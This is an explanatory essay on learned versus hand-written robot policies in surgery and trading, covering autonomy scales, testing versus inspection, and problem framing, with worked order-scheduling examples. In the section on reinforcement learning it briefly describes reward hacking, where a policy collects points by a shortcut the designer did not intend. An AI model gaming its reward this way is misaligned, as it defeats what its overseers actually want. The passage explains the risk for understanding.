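# Learning robots and human decision roles in surgery and trading

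## Robots, learned behaviour and the parts of a decision

In the narrow sense, a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response, such as an arm that mills a knee bone to a planned shape while tracking the position of the leg. In a broader sense, the word also covers software that takes in data and acts on it without a person working each step. A trading program that reads prices and sends orders to an exchange is a robot in this broader sense, and a filled order, like a surgical cut, is hard to reverse.

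The broad sense is useful for comparing surgery with trading because both professions have handed parts of their work to machines and face similar questions about which parts people should keep. Many of these machines are automation in the strict sense, meaning that they follow rules that people wrote in advance. Some newer systems learn their behaviour from data instead. A system of either kind may be semi-autonomous, which means that it can choose and carry out some steps alone while a person sets or approves other steps, or can stop them. The comparison is limited because a market, unlike tissue, consists of other buyers and sellers who react to what a program does, and because an order can take effect much faster than a stitch.

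### Policies and how to obtain one

Engineers describe the behaviour of such a system by its policy, the rule that turns what the system observes into its next action. In symbols:

action = π(observation)

Here π is the name of the rule, not the number used in geometry. For a surgical robot, the observation might be a camera image and the instruments' positions, and the action a movement of a fraction of a millimetre. For a trading program, the observation might be the latest prices, the time and the number of shares still to sell, and the action an order of a certain size. The system applies π repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next.

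The oldest way to get a policy is to write it by hand. Suppose a fund wants to sell 780,000 shares evenly over a US trading day of 390 minutes. A programmer can write:

shares to sell this minute = shares left ÷ minutes left

At the opening this gives 2,000 shares a minute. If buyers are scarce in the morning and 468,000 shares remain at the halfway point, the same line gives 2,400 a minute. Programs that split a large order into small ones and time them are called execution algorithms, and this is close to the simplest possible. Its pace changes during the day, but it doesn't learn, and anyone who reads the line can work out what it will do in any situation.

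Kaliardos and Hansman (1999), in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, call a process "Structured" if people can reduce it to well-defined rules before it goes into use. They class both human intuition and neural networks as "Unstructured". A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Deep learning fits a many-layered network to data so that it computes a function nobody wrote out. Although the network is a computer program and every multiplication in it is exact, it is Unstructured because its rule has not been stated in terms of the task. Kaliardos and Hansman thought the distinction depended partly on how well people understand a process, so a process can become Structured as analysis improves. They also saw a reason to leave some parts Unstructured, since the designer gives up control over how future decisions will come out but may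 gain flexibility in situations that nobody foresaw.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human actions. A surgeon sews with a robot's instruments while the system records, moment by moment, what the camera showed and how the surgeon moved the needle. Training then adjusts the parameters until the policy, π, responds to a stored image with a movement close to the stored one. Nobody has to explain how to sew. But the policy depends heavily on the recordings, and a small error can cause problems if it moves the needle somewhere it never went while the surgeon was sewing, because the recordings contain no example of what to do from there. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) point out in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* that large annotated collections of expert work are also scarce in surgery.

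That scarcity is one argument for reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Take tissue retraction, in which a gripper pulls a flap of tissue aside to uncover what lies beneath. A designer might award points for the area uncovered and deduct points for excessive force. The program tries a great many pulls, most of them bad at first, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Formally, it searches for the π with the highest expected total reward over a whole attempt,

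E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r₁ is the reward after the first action and r_T the reward after the last. Because the sum runs over the whole attempt, a pull that scores nothing at once can still be worth making if it allows a better one later.

The points may not capture what the surgeon wants, and the policy then collects them by a shortcut, which engineers call reward hacking. The other weakness is that the program has to practise in a simulator, because it cannot make thousands of bad pulls on a patient, and simulated tissue differs from real tissue. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of reinforcement learning and related methods in surgical robotics, from a search that ran to March 2026, and found only seven that paired results in simulation with results on physical equipment. Success rates on the physical equipment ranged from 50 percentage points lower than in simulation to 10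 points higher. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or an evaluation aligned with regulation. The reviewers found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy operating autonomously inside a living person.

### The parts of a decision

A decision has parts, and people and machines can each handle different ones, so asking whether a person or a machine "made the decision" is often a poor question. Much of the thinking about this began with undersea research. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely controlled submersibles and their manipulators, and set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between an operator and a computer. Later writers usually condense the scale. In the version printed in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014), the person does everything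 at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a complete set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person is told afterwards, until at level 10 the person has no part.

A single number of this kind combines several distinctions. Levels 2 to 4 concern who proposes an action, levels 5 and 6 who has the final say, and levels 7 to 9 mostly who is informed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates the type of automation from its level. The types are gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and a system can have a different level for each. On a trading desk where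 prices arrive automatically but a trader picks every order by hand, information gathering is highly automated but action selection is hardly automated at all. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* uses a similar division into four functions that a person or a computer can hold: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Surgery and trading require two more parts. The first is problem framing, which means settling what counts as the situation, the goal, the available options and the end of the task before anyone proposes an option. The other is reviewing how the task went afterwards. The six parts are therefore framing, proposing, choosing, carrying out, monitoring and reviewing, and a person's decision role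 is the part that person holds. Framing is easy to overlook because a finished program has its goal built in, but Kaliardos and Hansman observed that systems often need people where nobody can give an explicit measure of a good decision.

A patient with gallstones and repeated attacks of pain is to have a routine gallbladder removal by keyhole surgery, without a robot. The surgeon and patient frame the problem together by agreeing that the stones cause the pain, that removal is better than waiting, and that the surgeon may switch to an open operation if the view is poor. During the operation, the surgeon looks for the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder. If scarring hides them, the surgeon can keep dissecting, approach from the other end of the organ, or remove only part of it, and a colleague may suggest one of these options. The surgeon chooses, then clips and cuts while an assistant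 holds the camera, so more than one person carries out the operation. The surgeon watches for bleeding and leaking bile, while an anaesthetist watches breathing and circulation. Later, a pathologist may examine the organ, and the surgeon's department reviews the case if something went wrong.

Suppose that, before electronic trading, a pension fund wants to sell two million shares of a company, when ten million trade on an average day. The fund's portfolio manager frames the problem by deciding that all the shares must be sold by Friday and that the result will be judged against the price at the time of the order. A trader at the fund proposes either selling the whole block to a dealer at a discount or having a broker sell it in pieces on the exchange. Selling fast pushes the price down, but selling slowly exposes the fund to bad news in the meantime. The trader chooses to sell in pieces and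 telephones a broker, whose staff on the exchange floor decide when to sell each piece and agree the sales by voice. The trader and broker both watch the price, and the trader can call to stop the sales. Afterwards, the fund's staff compare the average sale price with the manager's benchmark.

The surgeon proposes, chooses, carries out and monitors within the same few seconds, often without putting any of it into words. In the share sale, different people already held those parts and communicated through orders. An order with a size, a price limit and a deadline is close to what a program can take as input, so carrying out a decision was probably easier to hand over to a machine in trading than in surgery. According to Cummings, surgical tools also lacked sensors reliable enough for a machine to correct its own errors as an autopilot does, so even the most advanced robotic surgery in 2014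 was still teleoperation, in which a surgeon guides the machine from a distance.

When machines take over the other parts of a decision, people tend to be left with monitoring. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted a growing number of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do.

### Levels of autonomy in surgical robots

*Medical robotics*, an editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), proposed six levels of automation for medical robots, including surgical ones, numbered 0 to 5. Engineers had already agreed such levels for road vehicles, but medical robots had none, and the editorial was meant to start a discussion.

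| Level of autonomy | What the robot does | What the person keeps | Example from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the user's commands | Every part of the decision | Teleoperated arms, including those that scale the surgeon's movements |
| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or supports a movement | Continuous control | Virtual fixtures, which are software limits on where a tool can go |
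| 2. Task autonomy | Performs a specific task once a person starts it | Setting the task, watching, intervening | A running suture along a line that the surgeon indicates |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates strategies for a task and performs one | Selecting or approving the strategy | An artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervision by a qualified doctor | A "robotic resident" under a senior surgeon |
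| 5. Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | None; in 2017 they placed it in science fiction |

At level 1 the surgeon steers the movement throughout. At level 2 the surgeon gives separate commands, and the machine does the sewing between them. Level 2 thus hands the machine one part of a decision, carrying out the task. Level 3 adds proposing, and level 4 adds choosing. The scale does not include reviewing, and it only implies framing, through the medical decisions of level 4. Yang and colleagues expected most of the specialist's work to move towards diagnosis and decision-making as the machines improved.

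*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) searched the 2015 to 2023 databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, and identified 49 surgical robots among 37,981 records. It placed 42 of them (86%) at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. The level 3 robots are the TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for hip and knee replacements; the iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, which proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide; and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. On these figures, Cummings's remark about teleoperation was right about most surgical robots but perhaps too sweeping. Lee and colleagues date the first clearance of both the biopsy robot and the hair robot to 2011, although later versions may have added some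 of the autonomy.

The 86% figure needs careful interpretation. Lee and colleagues used a scale that starts at 1, so teleoperated systems such as the da Vinci, whose arms the surgeon controls entirely, are at level 1, whereas Yang and colleagues would put them at level 0. The level 3 classification is also a little generous by the 2017 definitions, under which a level 3 surgical robot can work without close oversight, but the surgeon using the TSolution One watches the cutting tool throughout. Specialists may disagree about where a particular machine belongs. The review also counted robot models, regardless of how often hospitals use them. Only 19 of the 49 models had clinical testing data, including all three at level 3. The count ends in December 2023, and Shahid and colleagues still relied on it in August 2026.

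A robot can be highly autonomous without using a learned policy. Lee and colleagues found machine learning in the FDA submissions of only two of the 49 robots, and neither was at level 3. It helped those two align the system to the patient's anatomy, move the camera and measure in three dimensions. The makers of three more robots, including the ARTAS iX, advertised machine learning that did not appear in the FDA's summary documents. The TSolution One generates a plan for each patient and cuts the bone itself, but neither its FDA documents nor its marketing mentioned machine learning.

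## What separates learning robots from earlier automation

The TSolution One plans its cuts and mills the bone, apparently without machine learning, so a learning robot can't be defined by how much it does alone. What sets it apart is where its policy came from: people wrote the policy of earlier automation, whereas training produces the policy of a learning robot. For imitation learning, the calculation is roughly:

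choose θ to make Σ d(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ) as small as possible

Here θ stands for all the parameters, oᵢ for a recorded observation, aᵢ for what the surgeon did at that moment, and d for the distance between the surgeon's action and the policy's. The engineers heavily influence the result by picking the recordings, the network and d, but none of them writes down what the robot will do when the needle slips. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* (Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, 2022) defines machine learning similarly, as models that learn from data what their programmers did not know and produce outputs nobody explicitly programmed.

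The border is less sharp than this suggests. Trading is usually busier near the open and the close, so a programmer at the fund that sells 780,000 shares in a day might use past data to estimate how much of the day's trading falls in each of the 13 half-hours, and sell in those proportions. The 13 numbers come from data, but a trader can read each one and object to it. A small neural network could choose the order sizes instead, taking in 40 market measurements and passing them through two layers of 200 units. It would have 48,601 parameters, and hardly any of them would mean anything to a trader. The definition used by Vasey and colleagues included models as simple as logistic regression, a standard statistical formula with a modest number of coefficients, so it might cover both programs. For anyone who has to check the program, though, the version with 13 numbers is much closer to the hand-written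 rule.

A machine can also react to its surroundings without having learned anything, as the fund's one-line selling rule does when it changes its pace. A machine that has learned does not have to keep learning once it is in use. In a locked system, the parameters stay fixed, so the system applies the same function to every patient or order.

### Autonomy and learning as separate dimensions

Autonomy concerns how much happens without a person, and learning concerns where the policy came from. Crossing the two gives four combinations:

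| | People wrote the policy | Training produced the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **A person directs each action** | Teleoperated da Vinci | Software that tracks instruments or outlines anatomy while the surgeon operates |
| **The machine carries out a task alone** | Bone-milling robot; laser eye surgery; fixed-schedule execution algorithm | Learned suturing policy; learned execution algorithm |

Laser eye surgery shows how much a machine can do by following a program. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) describes how the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the patient's eye to the machine. One laser then cuts a flap in the cornea and another removes tissue beneath it, in a programmed sequence that the surgeon supervises. A fixed-schedule execution algorithm likewise sends one order after another without further approval from the trader.

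A learned suturing policy and a learned execution algorithm may do just as much without human help as earlier automated systems did. The suturing policy might be trained on recordings of surgeons, and the execution algorithm through reinforcement learning that rewards a good average price. To a trader, the learned algorithm could look almost identical to a fixed schedule, since both split one order into many small ones.

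A system can use machine learning and still have very little autonomy, and much of the research is on systems like that. Vasey and colleagues found 129 studies, from 2010 to May 2022, of machine learning for use during robotic surgery. They graded 97 at autonomy level 1, where the surgeon controls the robot throughout, 30 at level 2, two at level 3 and none higher. Of the 97, 35 modelled the surroundings, 18 located or tracked an object, 16 recognised events and 12 assessed the surgeon's skill. Only 13 dealt with controlling the robot and three with planning. The count is four years old and covers only laboratory work, since none of the studies involved patients. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern among robots on the US market. Of the two with machine learning in their FDA submissions, the Cirq was at level 1 and the Senhance at level 2.

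The two dimensions may still be related in practice. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) credits recent progress in machine learning with pushing surgical robots towards autonomy. That is plausible for soft tissue such as bowel and skin, which stretches and slides. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan made from a scan the week before still fits, and a programmer can write the rule for following it. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes EndoBot, an early robot that tied surgical knots by itself using what the paper calls a "hard-wired policy". It seems to have repeated the same motion without adjusting for where the instruments were placed. Learning is attractive for tasks like knot tying because nobody has written a rule that covers all the ways tissue can move.

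### One kind of robot at several levels

Levels of autonomy are a poor guide to this distinction, partly because specialists disagree about which level even a familiar machine belongs to. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at level 3 because its software proposes a plan, which the surgeon revises or approves. Their scale is based on who generates the options, selects one, carries it out and monitors it. To reach level 4, a robot would have to select the best plan itself, subject to the surgeon's approval, and be able to finish the operation without help.

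Gumbs and colleagues call robotic bone milling "a level-4 action on tissue" and rate laser eye surgery the same, based on whether a machine or a hand removes the tissue. They describe the surgeon validating the plan and matching it to the position of the real bone, while the robot does all the cutting under supervision. By the same reasoning, they place pacemakers and implanted defibrillators at level 5 "in all but name", because these devices sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved.

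Other writers give still other answers:

- Jorba-Garcia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery*, grade dental robots that drill the jaw to a plan, under continuous supervision, at level 2. That includes robots that reach the site and prepare the bone on their own once someone has defined the path in and out of the mouth.
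- Rivero-Moreno and colleagues give Robodoc, the forerunner of the TSolution One, level 0 for its first hip operations in 1992 and level 2 for knee replacement with a computer planning system in 2000. The TSolution One gets level 3.
- *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* (2025) calls Robodoc "fully autonomous", with an emergency stop button for the surgeon.
- The FDA, according to Lee and colleagues, has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, to make the point that none of the robots it has cleared is autonomous.

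Real differences between the machines explain some of the spread in grades, but probably not most of it. Level 0 is hard to defend for a robot that milled the thigh bone itself. Level 3 is a little awkward too. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues define it by a robot's ability to perceive the surgical setting and change the plan during the operation, yet they report that the TSolution One cannot tell tissue types apart and only makes planned cuts inside a set volume. It earns level 3 only for its planning. Even so, the level 3 grade from Lee and colleagues seems better founded than the level 4, because it reflects the surgeon's continuing need to accept the plan, which a grade based only on who holds the cutter would miss.

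Neither grade indicates whether a robot learns. The scales come from engineering standards, and Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, find the same four functions, from generating an option to monitoring it, in an international report on medical equipment. Hand-written code and neural networks can both perform all four. If the makers of the TSolution One replaced its planning software with a trained network that produced the same plans, its level would stay at 3. Shahid and colleagues accordingly use the same six levels for robots trained by reinforcement learning. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends a more detailed scheme, with separate dimensions for what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without input and who keeps authority, but none of the four shows whether people wrote the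 policy or training produced it.

Careful authors treat learning separately from autonomy. Lee and colleagues give it its own column in their table, and Gumbs and colleagues concede that the autonomy in their examples is "programmed rather than learned". Other people lose this distinction when they reuse the numbers. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) repeats the finding that 6% of FDA-cleared robots are at level 3, but describes them as able to suture or manipulate tissue on their own. The three robots at that level mill bone, position a biopsy needle guide and harvest hair. Because the article is about artificial intelligence, readers could easily conclude that robots that learned to suture are already being used on patients.

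### Two accounts of the divide

The central distinction in the robotics report that UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) adopted in September 2017 is between deterministic and cognitive robots. The physicist John Finney, who sat on the commission as a deputy from 2012 to 2017 (British Pugwash, *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*), summarises it in Finney (2019). A deterministic robot runs on algorithms whose actions people can predict, while a cognitive robot learns from experience, from human teachers and potentially on its own, and can make decisions that no programmer could predict. Finney adds that people can estimate a cognitive robot's behaviour only statistically, and that outside the environments in which it learned, its behaviour is in essence "random" and could be catastrophic.

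This account classifies systems by whether they learn rather than by how autonomous they are, which is a strength. The software that tracks instruments for a surgeon is classed as cognitive although it moves nothing, and the bone mill is classed as deterministic although it does all the cutting. But the account treats learning and unpredictability as one property, and the program with 13 fitted numbers shows that a system can learn and still be predictable. It also has only two categories, while a real robot may combine learned vision with a hand-written controller that moves the arm.

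Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, replace the two categories with grades. They begin with automated systems, such as a driverless underground train, which may respond differently to many inputs but always follow prescriptive rules. They define autonomy as the capacity for independent decision-making, which usually leads a system to learn and modify itself. At the lowest grade, a system finds the best strategy for a goal that somebody else set, as in reinforcement learning. At the next grade, it also sets sub-goals, building up skills that it later combines to complete the assigned task. At the top grade, open-ended learning, the robot is assigned only to learn as much as possible, and signals such as novelty, surprise or improving competence drive it to find new goals. Van Lier and colleagues think this grade is remote from most practical robotics, where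 people build machines for a specific purpose. They exclude the setting of one's own final goals from the scale, treating it as a mark of human autonomy.

Van Lier and colleagues define robots broadly enough to include trading programs, since they count virtual environments as well as physical ones. A learned suturing policy and a learned execution algorithm would both be at their lowest grade. A suturing system that worked out for itself that it should master gripping the needle first would be at the next grade. Gumbs and colleagues place the bone mill at level 4 out of 5, but it looks like an automated system in van Lier and colleagues' sense, so it may not be autonomous at all under their definition.

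*Acceptable Misalignment* separates the grades by whether the constraints fixed at design time determine the content of a system's behaviour or only its form. A prescriptive rule determines the content, while a general heuristic, such as "practise whatever you are improving at", determines only the form and leaves open which skills the system will acquire. So the grades measure how much the designers left undecided, which can increase gradually.

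The weakness is that learning becomes almost a condition of autonomy. A hand-written program might search thousands of possible drill paths and pick the shortest safe one. It finds a strategy for a given goal, as the lowest grade requires, but it has learned nothing and consists entirely of prescriptive rules. Definitions from the US Department of Defense, which Moniz (2013) quotes in *Robots and humans as co-workers*, fit this case better. Under these definitions, an automatic system follows a given path and corrects for small disturbances, while an autonomous system directs itself towards a goal. Moniz treats learning as an optional part of an autonomous system. Since most surgical robots in use today have no learned policy, a definition that allows for autonomy without learning is more practical for surgery.

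### Whether learning makes a difference in kind

There is a fairly simple argument that a learned policy differs in kind from a written one, whatever its level of autonomy:

1. Nobody wrote down the behaviour of a learned policy. Training left it spread across the parameters.
2. An inspector can check a policy line by line only if the lines state what the machine will do in terms of the task.
3. So nobody can check a learned policy line by line.
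4. Confidence that a machine will behave well in new situations has to come either from inspecting its policy or from testing it.
5. So trust in a learned policy must rest on testing, whereas a written policy allows both.

The TSolution One shows why it is useful to be able to inspect a robot's rules. It cuts everything inside a set volume, so anyone who knows this rule can foresee that it will also cut a ligament that strays into that volume. Surgeons therefore move the soft tissue out of the way first. People knew about this dangerous limitation without having to discover it on a patient. By contrast, nobody could tell from inspecting a learned suturing policy what it would do on scarred tissue. It might cope well, perhaps better than any written rule, but someone would have to try it to find out.

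Testing gives weaker assurance. If a policy completes 300 test stitches without a failure, a standard calculation puts its true failure rate below about 1 in 100, with 95% confidence. That holds only if later stitches resemble the tested ones, and failures are likely to come from those that don't. Although "random" is the wrong word, Finney is right to worry about unfamiliar environments.

A locked network is still a program. It gives the same output every time it receives the same image, and anyone can print out all its parameters. (Some learned policies include a random draw, but so do some hand-written ones.) Learned machines are therefore not governed by chance, and engineers can repeat a test exactly, knowing that the policy they tested is the policy in use. The argument above still holds, because it doesn't depend on randomness. The parameters only specify multiplications and additions,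 and an inspector who reads all 48,601 of them in the trading network still won't know what it does when the price drops 3% in a minute. The quickest way to find out is to test it by running it.

The other, more damaging objection is that large hand-written systems are opaque too. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* discusses the claim that robots' programming is becoming so complex that engineers can no longer know what the robots will do in novel situations, and that claim doesn't depend on learning. A defence report that Moniz quotes describes how hard it is to test software that interacts with a changing environment, especially for agencies used to running every path through a program and validating every requirement. A market is such an environment, so even a one-line execution algorithm can have effects that nobody would find by reading its code. People also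 already test machines that they could in principle inspect, such as the TSolution One.

Written programs and learned systems both need testing, but with a learned system engineers can do little else. A large written program is opaque mostly because of its size, and engineers can deal with size by dividing the program up, reading the part that matters and tracing a fault to particular lines. When they change those lines, they have at least some idea of what else will be affected. A learned policy has no faulty line to find, so engineers usually repair it by training it again with more or better data, which may change its behaviour in situations where it used to work. The difference therefore seems to be one of kind for a single policy, but closer to one of degree for a whole trading platform or operating-room system, where the policy is one component alongside millions of lines of code.

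The argument also leaves out a way to combine inspection with learning. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* suggests restricting the contexts in which people use a complex machine, and engineers can write some restrictions into the machine. A learned execution algorithm might propose any order, while a few readable lines of code reject every order above 5,000 shares or below a price the trader set. A surgical robot could have a boundary that the needle may not cross. An inspector can check these limits as easily as any other hand-written rule. However, Shahid and colleagues rarely found explicit safety constraints in the surgical studies they reviewed. The limits rule out some of the worst outcomes whatever the network has learned, but they don't prevent a badly placed stitch inside the boundary or a series of small, permitted orders that sells the shares too cheaply.

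## When the system frames the problem

The fund's goal determines whether a series of small orders has sold the shares too cheaply. A fund that expected bad news on Thursday might gladly accept a lower price on Wednesday. Someone has to frame the problem, including settling the goal, before anyone can say which order size is best.

### Setting a problem and solving it

The idea of problem framing owes a lot to Donald Schön, who studied how professionals, from architects to psychiatrists, think while they work. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) he called it "problem setting", meaning deciding what to pay attention to, which ends to pursue and which means to consider. He objected to accounts of professional skill that begin with the problem already set. According to Matuschak's reading notes, he was criticizing Herbert Simon, among others. Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial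 intelligence, treated practice as a search for the best solution within given limits.

Choosing among given options is different from setting the problem. A surgeon who picks one of two clips to close a duct is choosing, but one who finds dense scarring and changes the task from "remove the gallbladder" to "finish without injuring the bile duct" has set a new problem. In practice the two activities overlap. *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, Bennett's interview with Schön, describes designers who come to understand a problem differently with each move they make.

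Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what a problem needs to count as well structured. It needs a definite test that a machine could apply to any proposed solution. It also needs a way to represent the starting point, the goal, everything in between and the moves that connect them, along with an accurate account of what each move does in the real world. All of this must be possible with a practical amount of computation. Designing a house meets almost none of these requirements, because the architect starts with no test for a good house and may think of a new material halfway through.

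Simon thought the world rarely supplies well-structured problems, and that people structure them while preparing them for a solver. This is true even of chess, where the best move is well defined in principle but no program could compute it. Programmers instead used a score that approximates the strength of a position. The program then solved the problem of raising that score, which is not quite the same as the problem of winning.

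Simon and Schön disagreed less than the criticism suggests. Simon accepted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them once they are structured. But he saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason a machine would need a new kind of process to handle the ill-structured ones.

### Where a learned system can take over

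An engineer who writes a program by hand has to make much of the framing explicit, because the code needs a list of inputs, a rule for comparing outcomes and a condition for stopping. A learned system can take over part of this work in four areas: which features of the situation it represents, what it optimises, which actions it considers, and how it divides the task and when it stops.

A colour image of 640 by 480 points contains 921,600 numbers, and training determines which patterns in them affect the output. Ferreira's *Inscrutable processes* mentions programs for diagnosing skin cancer that came to associate cancer with a ruler in the photograph, because rulers appear more often beside cancerous lesions. Training had made the ruler part of the problem as the programs framed it, although no dermatologist would count it as part of the patient's condition.

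Designers using reinforcement learning have to write down a reward, even if it captures the goal badly, but those using imitation learning don't have to state any goal beyond resembling the recordings. Whatever goals the recorded surgeons or traders were pursuing become part of the policy, along with habits they might not defend if asked.

Engineers usually set which actions a system can take, but the system may consider far fewer than it is allowed to take. Simon described a chess program in which patterns on the board call up particular moves, and the program evaluates only those. Similarly, a learned execution algorithm allowed to send any order up to 5,000 shares might never send one above 800, even if a buyer wanted 5,000, because larger orders scored badly during training.

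When a robot sets its own sub-goals, as at the middle grade of autonomy that van Lier and colleagues describe, it divides the task instead of a person doing so. The division can change the result. Simon observed that an architect who designs the facade before the floor plan will end up with a different kind of house. Deciding when to stop also matters. A suturing policy trained on whole recordings has to learn from them when a wound counts as closed, and it may learn a different cue, such as the usual number of stitches.

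### Three ways to sell 100,000 shares

Suppose a fund has to sell 100,000 shares in two periods, x₁ in the morning and x₂ in the afternoon. Selling pushes the price down, and the cost of this market impact is

η(x₁² + x₂²), with η = 0.000001 dollars per share squared.

The amounts are squared because a larger order lowers the price further and also sells more shares at the lower price. Selling everything in the morning would cost $10,000. If the fund only wants to minimise impact, it should sell 50,000 shares in each period, which costs $5,000 in total.

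The fund may also worry that the price will fall over lunch while it still holds x₂ shares. It can add a risk penalty of the same size on those shares, ηx₂², so that the quantity to minimise becomes

η(x₁² + 2x₂²).

At the minimum, moving one share from the morning to the afternoon makes no difference, so 2x₁ = 4x₂. The fund therefore sells twice as many shares in the morning (about 66,667) as in the afternoon (about 33,333).

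A fund that wants its sales to blend in with everyone else's might ignore both costs and sell in proportion to the market's volume. If 30% of the trading happens in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, it sells 30,000 and then 70,000.

| Schedule | Impact cost | Impact cost plus risk penalty | Morning shares above or below the market's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 then 50,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 | 20,000 above |
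| 66,667 then 33,333 | $5,556 | $6,667 | 36,667 above |
| 30,000 then 70,000 | $5,800 | $10,700 | 0 |

Each of the three schedules is the best on one measure and is beaten on the other two. Framing the problem here means choosing the measure. Once someone has done that, choosing a schedule is easy.

Someone who sees only the trades can't infer the fund's objective from them. If the risk penalty has a weight k, so that the fund minimises η(x₁² + x₂² + kx₂²), the best schedule satisfies x₁ = (1 + k)x₂. Selling 80,000 and then 20,000 is therefore optimal for a fund with k = 3, even though it looks reckless. Every split that sells at least half in the morning is optimal for some k of zero or more, and every split is optimal for some pattern of market volume. So the observer can't call any schedule an error without knowing the objective.

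In these examples a person typed in the objective. Suppose the fund instead trains a network on its traders' records, and for orders like this one the traders sold 60,000 in the morning and 40,000 in the afternoon. The network learns to do the same. Its trades match those that k = 0.5 would produce, which gives risk half the weight of impact, but nobody chose that weight. The traders may not have been thinking about risk at all, and perhaps liked to finish most of the work before lunch. The records fit either motive, and the network will repeat the pattern on orders for which it makes no sense.

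The network's inputs and outputs are part of the frame, along with its objective. If the network doesn't receive market volume as an input, it can't follow it. Because its only outputs are two order sizes, it can't sell the whole block to a dealer or suggest waiting until tomorrow.

### Recognising a phase and deciding to stop

In surgery, much research trains networks to recognise from video which phase an operation has reached, such as dissection or the clipping of a duct. This looks like framing, because the phase determines what matters at that moment. Mostly, though, it is a choice from a list that people wrote. The last step of such a network typically turns a score z for each phase into a probability:

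p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ Σⱼ exp(z_j)

The probabilities add up to 1 across the listed phases. If an artery tears and blood fills the picture, the network still divides the whole probability among the normal phases, unless its engineers added a label for "none of these". An even spread of probabilities might serve as a warning, but only if someone has designed the system to respond to it.

The surgeon may respond to the torn artery by stopping, calling for help or converting to open surgery, which means operating directly through a larger incision. These decisions change the task, and a policy may not have them as options. The camera robot in *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has far fewer options. Its network processes the camera image ten times a second and selects backward, hold or forward on each of three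 axes, which gives 27 combinations. Other software calculates how far to move. When the lens is dirty, the robot withdraws the camera, washes and wipes it, and returns it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the robot on silicone and on pig tissue outside the body. Its error in centring the work was 35% lower than when a junior surgeon held the camera, and the picture shook 62% less. The tests were small, and the surgeon could correct the robot by voice, so the figures measure the robot and surgeon together. None of the 27 combinations means "this operation should stop". That is reasonable for a camera holder with a surgeon at the table, but it would be a serious gap in a robot that cut unattended. Some systems rely on a person even for the simpler judgement of which phase the operation is in, as the surgeon did for a robotic appendectomy on a rabbit.

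Adding "call the surgeon" to the list of actions would help, but someone would still have to decide when the robot should use it. Suppose the designers of a reinforcement-learning policy deduct 1 point for each call and 50 points for an injury. The policy then does best by calling whenever a call would lower the chance of injury by more than 2 percentage points. If the penalty for an injury is 20 points instead, the threshold rises to 5 percentage points. By choosing the penalties, the designers decide how cautious the robot should be, possibly without noticing. An imitation policy would learn its threshold from the recordings, which would contain no calls for help if the engineers kept only smooth operations.

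### Whether systems frame problems or inherit frames

The argument that learned systems frame problems follows fairly directly from the definition. In the sale that copied the 60/40 habit, something other than the portfolio manager, the traders or the engineers settled how much risk should count. Kaliardos and Hansman likewise held that people who select a neural network's training data only constrain the resulting decision process. If training fixed the frame and no person did, it seems natural to credit the system with the framing.

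Simon's work also makes machine framing plausible in principle. A robot's internal picture of the world always leaves things out, but Simon argued that the robot could keep revising it as it met new facts. It would then face a well-structured problem at each moment, though the problem would keep changing. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) reexamined this claim after more than 40 years of further research. Reed agreed that the same principles of information processing apply to all problems, but found that they apply differently as problems become less structured. Both works are weak evidence about any particular suturing policy or execution algorithm, because Simon argued from sketches of possible programs and Reed compared types of problem, such as puzzles, classroom exercises and design tasks.

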